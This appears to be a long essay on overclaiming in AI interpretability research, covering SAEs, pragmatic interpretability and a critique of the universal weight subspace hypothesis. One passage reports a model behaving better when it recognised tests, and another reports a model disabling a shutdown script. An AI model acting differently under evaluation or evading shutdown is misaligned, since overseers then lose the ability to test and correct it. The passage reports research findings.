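A broad claim can still hold. In most of the claims that narrowed or failed, researchers went further and described a structure as universal or as the main reason for a behavior. Many of these claims began with a real structure, such as the clock-like circles in networks that do modular addition. Researchers had good evidence that the structure existed in the networks they studied, but had done much less to look for networks without it or for another mechanism that could produce the same behavior.

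## Overclaiming and the incentives behind it

To overclaim is to make a claim that is broader or stronger than the evidence supports. An overclaim can still turn out to be true. For example, a researcher who found induction heads in one small transformer and announced that all transformers with two or more layers form them would have overclaimed, even though later tests in other models supported the claim.

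Overclaiming is different from error. If test data leak into a probe's training set and the author reports the inflated accuracy, the wording fits the evidence the author had, but the evidence is wrong. Speculation isn't overclaiming as long as the author marks it, as Olah and colleagues did in 2020 when they called their three claims speculative. Overclaiming doesn't require dishonesty either, because an author can overstate the evidence without knowing it, and a reader can rarely tell from a paper whether the author knew. It can also arise between papers, when one author cites another's marked speculation as a finding.

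### How often wording exceeds the method

Joshi and colleagues, who matched interpretability claims to three rungs of evidence, also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of a claim sits on a higher rung than the method behind it. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model working under human oversight, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers. It rated each method as 1 (association), 2 (intervention) or 3 (counterfactual), and rated the wording on the same scale. The gap is then

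gap = max(0, wording rating − method rating)

A probe is a rung 1 method, and the study's codebook puts the verb "encodes" on rung 3, so the claim "the model encodes sentiment" has a gap of 2 if the only evidence is a probe. Patching is a rung 2 method. If a researcher patches some attention heads and claims to have found "the circuit" for a task, that claim has a gap of 1, because "the" implies that there is no other circuit, which is a rung 3 claim.

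Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%), and 12.4% had a gap of 2. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so authors don't seem to drop their qualifications mainly in abstracts, where space is short.

These figures are less reliable than they look. When the researchers reran the same AI model with a single fixed prompt, the rate fell to 41.9%. Across seven AI models, it ranged from 34% to 66%. The models' agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance for agreement on each of the two underlying ratings. Agreement on what a method can establish met the threshold at 0.66, but agreement on what a sentence asserts fell short of it at 0.56.

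People disagree about that too, and the word "encodes" shows why. The codebook puts it on rung 3, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. So a probing paper that uses the word has the largest possible gap under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. The study also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional verbs or the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0%.

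Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the ratings was strongly worded but also strongly supported, since several groups had replicated it. The rate measures how far the wording could mislead a reader, which matters most for readers outside the field.

The study is also limited for judging sweeping theories because its formula compares only the strength of the method and the claim, not their scope. An author who ablates some heads in GPT-2 small and writes that they affect the output of language models in general gets a gap of zero, because both the method and the wording are on rung 2. The 53.5% therefore hardly includes the most typical overclaim in a sweeping theory, which is stretching a finding from a few networks to all of them.

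### Unstated assumptions and unreported failures

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined the identification assumptions that papers leave out. These are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to single out the claimed cause. For example, a researcher who patches activations assumes that patching doesn't activate a normally unused path through the network.

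None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a section that listed such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. In eight, the authors wholly or partly treated a good score, such as the share of a behavior that a circuit reproduces, as if it established the cause. The other two were about how these methods fail. But one person did all the rating, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit can't show how common the problem is.

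They then had two people rate 30 papers independently. Again the raters found no dedicated section on assumptions, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would have missed one in the main text. They judged that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The raters' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, again on a scale where 0 is chance. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. But high agreement that the assumptions were missing would also have supported their case, so the result could hardly have counted against it.

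The largest review, Zhou, Huang and Li's *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026), comes from a neighboring field. The researchers used an AI model to extract information from 3,575 papers that apply interpretability methods to genes, proteins and similar data. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the AI model 98% of the time. About 86% of the papers used a single method. Nearly half checked the explanation by looking at it, and 2.81% tested it with a laboratory experiment. Most reported one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, and typically didn't say how many others the authors had looked at.

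They also showed how this habit can hide a method's failures. They trained three kinds of model to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, then used five interpretability methods to rank which letters of the DNA sequence mattered. Averaged over models and proteins, the correlation between any two methods' rankings was no higher than 0.4. The methods usually found the binding site of a protein whose site is long and distinctive, but almost always missed the sites of two proteins whose sites resemble the surrounding DNA. An author could still have found a few sequences where the explanation fit and published only those.

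Most of these genomic papers explain individual predictions and don't propose theories of networks. The search terms also included "attention mechanism", so some of the papers may have used attention only to build a model. The review is good evidence that selective reporting is common among researchers who use interpretability as a tool, but weaker evidence about those who develop the theories.

### Proposed causes and the evidence for them

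The claim that incentives cause overclaiming needs evidence that the incentives exist and that they change what authors write. None of these audits varied an incentive and recorded the effect on wording. The only evidence that career rewards, the prestige of large laboratories and hopes for safety cause overclaiming is testimony. Testimony has some value, especially when researchers describe their own mistakes, but it can't show how common a motive is.

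The best-documented condition behind overclaiming is the lack of a shared measure of success. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a survey of papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Most of the accepted papers on explainability proposed new methods, and very few dealt with definitions, evaluations or applications. Computer vision researchers agreed for years that a better score on ImageNet meant progress, but interpretability researchers have no similar measure to help them recognize a wrong theory.

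In a well-known experiment, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods, such as removing parts and recording activity, to a simulated microprocessor whose design is fully known. The methods turned up plausible patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which suggests that such patterns can badly mislead researchers.

The pilot study offers a hint that researchers make more restrained claims when their goals are measurable. The average rate of gaps was 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers, whose authors can report whether a system worked. But this is a correlation, there were only seven applied papers, and the two groups also differ in method and vocabulary.

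Many people believe that reviewers and readers reward a good story. Showing that reviewers favor strong claims would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, or sending reviewers two versions of the same paper. Srinivas helped organize a 2023 workshop that explicitly asked for papers on applications, and was surprised by how few arrived, so rejection by reviewers can't be the only reason such papers are scarce. The equal rates in abstracts and main text are also consistent with new researchers picking up the habit of using words like "encodes" and "the circuit" from older papers.

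Authors tend to cite hypotheses in their broadest form, as many do when they invoke the linear representation hypothesis to justify a tool. Anyone can check this by comparing a citation with its source, without relying on testimony. An author who needs a reason to train a probe gains nothing by adding that the evidence covers only some features. A careful claim can therefore become a sweeping one through citation, even though nobody has written a sweeping paper. We don't know how often authors do this to strengthen their case and how often they haven't read the original closely.

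Whatever causes overclaims, they survive partly because replication is expensive. Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, estimates that retraining one large public collection of SAEs would cost over $200,000 in computing time. Outsiders can't rerun experiments on a commercial model's internals at all. But cost can't be the whole explanation, since many circuit studies use GPT-2 small, which runs on a laptop. For those studies, the problem may be that useful checks don't reach other researchers. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that replications, failed attempts and small corrections often end up in chat servers, social media threads and private messages.

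Press attention is the most speculative of the proposed causes. In medicine, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared press releases from British universities with the studies they described, and found that about a third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the studies did. The audits of interpretability papers didn't record press coverage, so we can only guess whether the prospect of it affects how researchers in this field write.

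### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

Several of these causes combined in the history of SAEs. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of its model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up a feature for it. In Potts's account, people then treated interpretability and SAEs as practically the same thing until late March 2025. Potts had warned in August 2024 that the enthusiasm was premature, because SAEs had no record of success that justified neglecting the alternatives.

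Potts blames prestige for much of this. The bridge demonstration included no comparison with simply prompting the model, yet it persuaded the field. Critical evaluations had little effect until influential insiders turned against SAEs, and then opinion changed abruptly. This is one participant's view, and Potts is not neutral, having helped develop both a rival method and AxBench, the comparison in which SAEs did badly. A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's later change of strategy similarly blamed a "genius worship culture" around the field's founders.

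The insiders' account is somewhat different. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority. They had expected a detector built from a few SAE directions to recognize harmful requests hidden in unfamiliar jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe, but the probe was nearly perfect and the SAE detector was clearly worse. They wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. Negative results from several other groups, on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, helped persuade them. So outside criticism did influence at least the team whose announcement seems to have mattered most.

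We can't tell from the timing which account is right. AxBench appeared in January 2025 and the announcement came in March, so people in the field would have changed their minds at about that time whether they were following the evidence or famous researchers.

Researchers who hope interpretability will make AI safer have a strong reason to want sweeping claims about it to be true. Smith and colleagues say that the large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs could transform everything else people wanted from interpretability. That is a reasonable argument for funding a long shot, but it isn't evidence that the long shot will succeed, and people who urgently want it to succeed can easily confuse the two. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* is unusually frank about this. Promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline,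 which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described "significant tactical errors" in the team's 2024 work on SAEs. The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active directions. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a smaller error affected what an SAE could be used for. This is first-hand evidence that the lack of a measure of success slowed one team down, though the team was explaining a change of strategy and so had a reason to describe its old approach as a mistake.

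The reaction against SAEs may have gone too far as well. Smith and colleagues had used SAEs to find that their harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial formatting, and they did not call SAEs useless. Potts is critical of SAEs but considers the sudden loss of interest as irrational as the earlier enthusiasm. The technical dispute continued in 2026, when Korznikov and colleagues criticized the usual measures of SAE quality and Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAE steering.

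### In defense of qualitative research

Some of what critics call overclaiming may be normal in a young science. Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to compare. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed every explanation for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no significance test among the listed explanations could have revealed the omission. They argue that in such a field, researchers learn more from looking closely at many examples than from a single number.

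They also apply the charge of false rigor to quantitative work. A common type of paper defines a metric, asserts that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measures it with great care. But the metric may not track the property, and error bars can't show whether it does. In one example from their own work, a change to SAE training looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

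Olah and Jermyn judge a qualitative result by what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. When Robert Hooke drew the cells he saw under a microscope, he didn't need a statistical test to show they were real, and it didn't matter how many uninteresting specimens he had left out. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" this way, and they mention saliency maps, where the striking structure may come from the photograph rather than the network.

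This is a good defense of claims that something exists, but not of sweeping theories. Hooke could show from one slice of cork that cork has cells, but not that all living things do. Schwann made that larger claim more than 170 years later, after people had examined many kinds of tissue.

Potts shares some of this sympathy for free exploration but worries that, without common benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while an outsider with a better idea has no quick way to prove it. Olah and Jermyn's fear that metrics mislead a young field is also justified, as the SAE scores showed. The two worries are compatible, because a benchmark can help outsiders get attention without being the only way to judge work.

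In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recommends judging the field claim by claim instead of dismissing it, and points out that people once regarded neural networks as a dead end. Potts also thinks interpretability researchers worry more about their methods than anyone else in AI, and doesn't accept that their field is in worse shape than others. The audits can't confirm or refute this. None of them applied the same ratings to another branch of machine learning, so 53.5% might be high, low or ordinary.

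Critics have incentives to overclaim too, so the criteria for judging sweeping theories apply equally to sweeping criticisms. A paper that overturns a famous result attracts more attention than one that confirms it, and a call for reform sounds more urgent if the situation seems dire. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for never addressing a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised, but by their own account Makelov's paper came out a year after Wang's. Lan and colleagues open with the conflicting explanations of how small networks combine permutations, and call such ambiguity unacceptable for medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles. The conflict was real, but nobody had proposed using those networks for medical diagnosis.

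### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The Google DeepMind team had been aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it responded to its disappointment by changing what it counts as success. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, presents the new approach. Researchers choose a concrete safety goal and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

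The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts and worked better than SAE directions. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it is still hard to verify that such an intervention removes only the model's awareness of the test and doesn't cause bad behavior in some other way.

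A few months earlier, Potts had written that interpretability had no real success story in safety. OpenAI had recently had to fix an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, and as far as the public knew, no analysis of the model's internals had helped. The Sonnet case may be such a success story, and it required no general theory of features.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation, but when researchers read the model's reasoning, they found that it seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown had priority, it always complied. A team committed to elaborate tools might have spent months looking for a self-preservation circuit. Google DeepMind admits that researchers, including its own, have a strong bias toward methods that are "exciting"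 and "fancy".

Proxy tasks make overclaiming harder because they replace a vague question, such as whether an SAE has found the true features, with one that can be answered. But they can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it ought to lie would do well on a test where models often write this, but it would miss lies told without such a statement. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. The pragmatic approach therefore still needs some account of why a method works.

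Other critics fear that the approach will drive out basic science. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, or would have got far with plans that had to prove useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when the two standards coexist, work that raises a score displaces work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind says only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach, not that ambitious reverse engineering should stop.

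The turn toward proxy tasks is useful but limited for judging a sweeping theory. A steering vector can work even if the theory behind it is false, so its success is only weak evidence for the theory. But if a theory predicts something that its rivals don't, testing that prediction can serve as a proxy task. Google DeepMind accepts this kind of test, and its example is that if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests.

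### Proposed reforms

The easiest reform is to ask authors to state what they assume and how far their claim extends. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask which rung the method and the claim are on, which alternatives the author hasn't ruled out, and where the result applies "and not beyond". Someone who had written "we found the circuit for choosing names" might then write "in GPT-2 small, ablating these heads lowers accuracy on sentences from these 15 templates". Researchers may avoid the narrower version because it is less memorable.

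Lin and Liu would go further and require a numbered list of assumptions, with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each important one. They follow the example of econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Economists still disagree, but critics can see which assumptions to challenge. Lin and Liu recognize that authors could fill such a section with boilerplate. Their own raters had low agreement on what counts as disclosure, which suggests that reviewers would struggle to enforce the rule without many worked examples.

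Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can add replications, criticisms and partial results to a paper at any time. It would also record which claims depend on which others. If new evidence showed that SAEs miss many features, readers could find every paper that relied on an SAE's list of features being complete. This would be especially useful for sweeping theories, because hundreds of papers can depend on one hypothesis. But the incentives that discourage replication now would also discourage contributions to the platform. Lan and colleagues call for a community effort but don't explain what contributors would gain.

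Running a paper's code catches problems that no reader could find in the text. In several early grid cell papers, for example, the program computed something other than what the paper described. Bai and colleagues want authors to submit code, data and a guided walkthrough so that reviewers or AI agents can run these checks routinely. But the checks can miss an overclaim, because an experiment on one model gives the same numbers every time, even if the paper's title refers to all models.

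Preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data, is meant to limit selective reporting. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers in their sample supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted on the basis of the plan alone. Part of the difference may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier hypotheses. In interpretability, Shi and colleagues' failed predictions about the Platonic hypothesis are similarly informative because readers know what the researchers had expected. Olah and Jermyn's argument implies that researchers cannot preregister a discovery, but after making one they can preregister a test of it on the next ten networks.

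AI agents could make all of this cheaper. The ratings by eight AI models in the pilot study cost about $139, less than a day of an expert's time. How far to trust such ratings depends on the question. An AI model was right 98% of the time about facts such as how many methods a genomic paper used, but in only 48% of cases did seven models all agree on whether a claim had a gap. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but part of the disagreement comes from words that authors use in two senses, and a better model can't remove that ambiguity. For now, agents are useful for flagging such sentences and asking the author which sense they meant.

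## The criteria applied to one paper: the universal weight subspace hypothesis

Readers often have to judge a sweeping theory before anyone knows whether it is correct, as with the universal weight subspace hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues published the hypothesis in December 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026.

The questions are best asked in this order: scope, possible refutations, baselines, settings, then rival explanations. Scope comes first because nobody can choose a suitable baseline or recognize a refutation without knowing exactly what the claim is.

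### The hypothesis and the method

Each row of a layer's weight matrix is a list of numbers. A weight subspace is the set of all rows you can make by adding multiples of a few fixed directions. According to the hypothesis, networks with the same architecture share such a subspace in each layer.

The method, in its simplest form, is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most:

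1. Take the same layer from every model and stack the rows of all the matrices.
2. Subtract the average row.
3. Find the direction that explains the most variance, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Keep the first few directions and rebuild every model from them.

Suppose that three models each have a layer with two rows of four numbers:

| Model | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
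| A | (10, 1, 0, 0) | (−10, −1, 0, 0) |
| B | (10, 0, 1, 0) | (−10, 0, −1, 0) |
| C | (10, 0, 0, 1) | (−10, 0, 0, −1) |

The average row is zero, so the second step changes nothing. In PCA, the direction (30, 1, 1, 1) explains 602/606, or 99.3%, of the variance. Storing that direction once, plus one coefficient for each row, takes 10 numbers instead of 24. The saving grows with the number of models.

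Kaushik and colleagues applied this method, and an extension of it for larger arrays, to models. They downloaded most of these models from the public site Hugging Face.

| Models | Number | Starting point | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B | 500 | One base model | Score of 72.3 on unseen tasks, compared with 73.7 for the original adapters |
| LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion XL | About 300 | One base model | Image–text match of 19.83, compared with 19.73 |
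| Vision transformers | About 500 | Fine-tuned, mostly from one model | Accuracy of 87.8% for unseen models, compared with 91.3% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 | 50, 177 and 8 | Mostly fine-tuned | A few directions explain much of the variance |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | From scratch | Accuracy of 80.4% for unseen models, compared with 81.0% |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch | Image quality score of 3.204, compared with 3.208 |
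| Geometry Distributions, which generate 3D shapes | 20 | From scratch | Error of 0.087, compared with 0.051 |

"The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis" reports that about 16 directions per layer explain most of the variance in the adapters and the vision transformers. It also reports that the shared subspace takes 19 times less memory than the 500 Mistral adapters and up to 100 times less than the vision transformers.

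### Three different scopes

The title sets no limits on the claim. In the abstract, Kaushik and colleagues claim that networks with the same architecture converge "regardless of initialization, task, or domain", and they repeat this phrase on their project page. They are more careful in the introduction, where they write that networks "often" learn a shared subspace that is "largely independent" of how the networks started.

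The experiments cover much less. About 1,500 of the models are fine-tuned versions of a few pretrained ones, and fewer than 50 are known to have been trained from scratch. The caption of the first figure describes "500 randomly initialized ViT models", but the appendix lists the same collection as "Finetuned Models". Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so a fine-tuned model can't show that initialization doesn't matter.

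The collections are also less varied than their size suggests, because many of the models are closer to repeated measurements than to independent ones. Kaushik and colleagues call their GPT-2 models heterogeneous, but about 120 of the roughly 200 on their list come from one user, with names such as "GPT2SP-mesos" and "GPT2SP-moodle". Many of the vision transformers have names that differ only in a learning rate or a dropout setting.

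Kaushik and colleagues also make a much larger claim, that each architecture has an "ideal" subspace that models approach as their data and training improve. They say explicitly that they have not verified it, so they are openly speculating, not overclaiming.

### What would have refuted it

Kaushik and colleagues don't say how many directions would be too many or what accuracy would be too low. They say the quality of the extracted subspace depends on the number and quality of the available models. This is reasonable, but it means they could blame a failure on the models.

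The revision makes this problem worse by adding a suitability score for collections of models. The score depends on the number of models, how variance is distributed within each weight matrix, and how similar that distribution is across models. One of its factors is 1 − exp(−N/20), where N is the number of models, so nine ResNets can't score above about 0.36. They scored 0.018. Kaushik and colleagues treat the ResNets' high accuracy after reconstruction as support for the hypothesis, and because of the low score they describe it as something like a lower bound. If accuracy had been low, they would presumably have blamed the collection rather than the hypothesis.

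The tests on unseen models are better evidence because they could have failed. The researchers left out one model, found the subspace from the others, and used that subspace to rebuild the one they had left out. If each adapter had changed Mistral in a different direction, the rebuilt adapters would have lost most of what they had learned.

Neither of the paper's main theorems makes the claim more testable. The first shows that the estimated subspace approaches the true one as the number of tasks grows, with error shrinking as 1/√T for T tasks. But it assumes that variation between tasks is concentrated in a limited number of directions, which is most of what the experiments need to show. The second, new in the revision, gives conditions under which two separately trained networks end up with similar subspaces. One condition is that both networks learn from the same data distribution, so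 the theorem can't explain why networks trained on unrelated data would have similar subspaces. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that another condition, about which directions training selects, remains unproven for most networks.

### Baselines for a shared starting point

The toy models above are fine-tuned copies of a base model with the rows (10, 0, 0, 0) and (−10, 0, 0, 0). Fine-tuning changed a different column in each model, so the changes have no direction in common. The shared direction still explains 99.3% of the variance because it mostly describes the base model. If we rebuild the models from it, all three get the same first row, (10, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and the differences between them are lost. If we instead subtract the average of the three models before running PCA, the remaining variance splits equally between two directions.

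Real fine-tuned models could produce the same picture. Kaushik and colleagues subtract a "feature-wise" average. If this means one average per column, as it does for the adapters, the pretrained matrix stays in the data and dominates the result. If it means one average per matrix entry, taken across all models, that average is close to the pretrained model, and the last step adds it back to every rebuilt model. Either way, a rebuilt model could classify images well mainly because it resembles the pretrained one.

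A simple baseline would show how much the shared directions contribute to the accuracy of the rebuilt vision transformers. The analysis leaves out each model's first and last layers, which depend on the task. A researcher could keep those layers, replace everything between them with the pretrained weights, and measure accuracy. If accuracy stayed near the rebuilt models' 87.8%, the shared directions would have contributed very little.

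The paper's first figure also includes a reference line for models with unrelated directions, but fine-tuned models should beat it easily because they are related by construction. In another comparison, the researchers rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the directions left over after removing the main ones, and performance dropped sharply. This shows that the main directions carry information the adapters need. But the leftover directions explain less variance by definition, so they would probably do worse even if the adapters had little in common.

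The adapters are still the best evidence among the fine-tuned models, because an adapter stores only the change to the base model. Each of the 500 adapters has rank 16, which gives 8,000 vectors per layer. In one of an adapter's two matrices, each vector has 4,096 numbers. If these vectors were random and unrelated, the top 16 directions would explain only about 1% of the variance, far less than the reported majority.

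The adapters may also share random starting values as well as a base model. In standard LoRA training, one of an adapter's two matrices starts with random numbers and the other with zeros. If all 500 adapters started from the same random numbers, the 16 vectors in the random matrix could alone produce about 16 shared directions. Analyzing the two matrices separately would help test this explanation, since a shared random start can't directly explain structure in the matrix that began at zero.

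Two of the practical comparisons leave out a competing method. In one, Kaushik and colleagues fixed the shared directions and trained only the coefficients for language tasks, which averaged 84.0, compared with 83.7 for LoRA. They followed the setup of an earlier method called VeRA, which trains small scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, but their results table doesn't include VeRA. Including it would have helped show whether learned directions are better than random ones.

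The second comparison concerns model merging, which combines several models into one. The shared-subspace method kept 83.5% of the original accuracy on average over eight tasks, while the best competing method kept 68.0%. But the competing methods produced a single set of weights for all tasks, while the shared-subspace method kept separate coefficients for each task and used the matching ones at test time. The revision includes this caveat. A comparison with another method of compressing the eight models would be fairer.

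### Directions, models and layers

The number of directions matters a great deal. In the revised ResNet experiment, the researchers kept enough directions to explain a chosen share of the variance, then measured average accuracy on five datasets. The original networks averaged 81.0%.

| Variance kept | Accuracy, target model included | Accuracy, target model left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
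| 70% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

A subspace that captures what the abstract calls "majority variance" can therefore lose about 24 percentage points of accuracy. The important measure is how many directions the network needs to keep working, but many of the paper's plots show only variance.

The result also depends on which models are used to find the subspace. For nine unseen tasks, Mistral adapters rebuilt from the directions of 50 other adapters scored 55.8. The score rose to 66.1 with 150 adapters, 71.9 with 250, and 72.3 with 450. Kaushik and colleagues take this as a sign that the subspace is found quickly and further models add little. The leveling off after 250 adapters supports this reading. But 50 adapters already supply 800 vectors per layer, which should be plenty for estimating 16 strong directions, so the improvement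 between 50 and 250 suggests that new tasks also need directions that the first 50 adapters rarely used.

Many layers are unsuitable for the analysis by the revision's own criteria, which keep 18 of 40 layers in the vision transformers, 23 of 49 in GPT-2, 116 of 224 in LLaMA-3 and 179 of 216 in Flan-T5. For StyleGAN2, the researchers relaxed the threshold because the strict one would have removed most of the usable layers. They disclosed this, but a claim about every layer also needs results for the excluded layers.

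The same adapter can also be written in many ways, because its effect on the model is the product of its two matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Kaushik and colleagues note in the revision that they analyzed the stored matrices, so the variances could change if someone rewrote the same adapters in an equivalent form. They suggest analyzing the product instead, which would remove this ambiguity.

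### Other explanations for the same data

The fine-tuned models share a starting point, which is enough to predict most of their results, as readers pointed out online within days of the paper's release. Transformers trained from scratch lack that shared starting point, so they might behave differently. If we reorder the neurons in one layer and make the matching change in the next, the network's output stays the same but its weight matrices look different. Nothing makes two separately trained transformers order their neurons the same way, whereas fine-tuned copies keep the order of their base model. The paper's method matches the shapes of the matrices but doesn't align their neurons.

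Low-rank structure inside each model could also contribute. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* reports that a few directions are often enough to describe a single weight matrix in a language model, and links this to how gradients behave during training. Stacking 50 slightly different copies of such a matrix would give a few strong directions even if the fine-tuning runs had nothing in common.

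The architecture probably explains the ResNet results. These networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image, and the revised analysis treats each kernel as a row. ResNet-50 has 52 convolutional layers after the first. In 36 of them a kernel is a single number, so one direction reproduces every layer perfectly. In the other 16 a kernel is a 3×3 grid, so nine directions are always enough. Finding that 16 or fewer directions are enough would therefore not support the hypothesis, because the kernel sizes guarantee it.

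The 3×3 kernels still show a real pattern. Explaining 80% of the variance in random kernels would take eight of the nine directions. The paper reports 2.1 million coefficients at that threshold for a network with about 1.26 million 3×3 kernels, so trained kernels apparently take fewer than two directions each on average. This is plausible because neighboring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. The positions in a kernel are also fixed, so separately trained networks can be compared without matching their neurons.

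*On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) had already reported similar regularities, using a more careful comparison. Guth and Ménard separated the spatial part of the weights from the part that connects channels, and aligned the networks before comparing them. For a range of layers in VGG-type networks, the main directions appeared to be the same across different sets of natural images. This claim is narrower than the universal weight subspace hypothesis, and the method is better suited to separately trained networks.

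The 3D shape generators are the most relevant test of the broad claim, because they started from different random weights and the analyzed layers are ordinary matrices. Even with 95% of the variance kept, the average error rose by 71%, with large differences between shapes. Each model had also helped to define the subspace used to rebuild it. Most importantly, the results include the error but not the number of directions needed to keep 95% of the variance. The good reconstructions would be striking evidence for the hypothesis if that number was a small fraction of the possible directions, but unsurprising if it was most of them.

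Networks can also share structure in their outputs without sharing weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao et al., 2024) found that the predictions of many different networks follow similar low-dimensional paths during training. For linear networks, it showed that this depends critically on the structure of the task. So a regularity in what networks learn may come from the data, and it doesn't imply that their weights lie in a common subspace.

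### Strengths of the paper and its revision

The paper does several things that many papers with sweeping claims don't. Kaushik and colleagues list most of the models they used, so readers can see how many of the GPT-2 models came from one user. They tested whether rebuilt models still work, and often left the target model out. They used hundreds of models that other people had trained for other purposes, so they couldn't have tuned the training settings to produce the result.

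The revision also improves on the original. The original version had five ResNets trained from scratch, and the accuracy of one, which recognized pet breeds, fell from 93.5% to 83.8% after reconstruction. The revision has nine, adds the two kinds of generator, and reports accuracy at several variance thresholds. It also states limits on the merging comparison and the adapter analysis. By Lakatos's standard, these changes are mostly refinement, although the abstract's "regardless of initialization" is still broader than the new evidence.

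### Verdict

The evidence supports a limited version of the hypothesis, in which adapters trained on one base model share enough weight structure that you can rebuild new ones from a few hundred existing ones with little loss, and separately trained image classifiers share a few spatial patterns in their small kernels. Fully fine-tuned models also compress fairly well, but that may be mostly because they share a starting point. It is still unknown whether separately trained transformers converge on a common weight subspace.

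One experiment that could change this verdict is to train about 30 small transformers from different random weights on unrelated data, such as English text, computer code and protein sequences. The researcher would then count the directions needed to keep held-out models accurate, with and without matching the neurons first. The null baseline would be matrices with the same distribution of variance but randomly rotated directions. If the count leveled off far below the baseline as models were added, the broad claim would have its first strong support. If the count kept rising like the baseline even after matching, the claim would be false for these transformers.

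The other experiment, the replacement test for fine-tuned vision transformers, needs no new training. If models with pretrained middle layers did much worse than models rebuilt from the shared directions, the subspace would contain something the tasks have in common beyond the pretrained weights.
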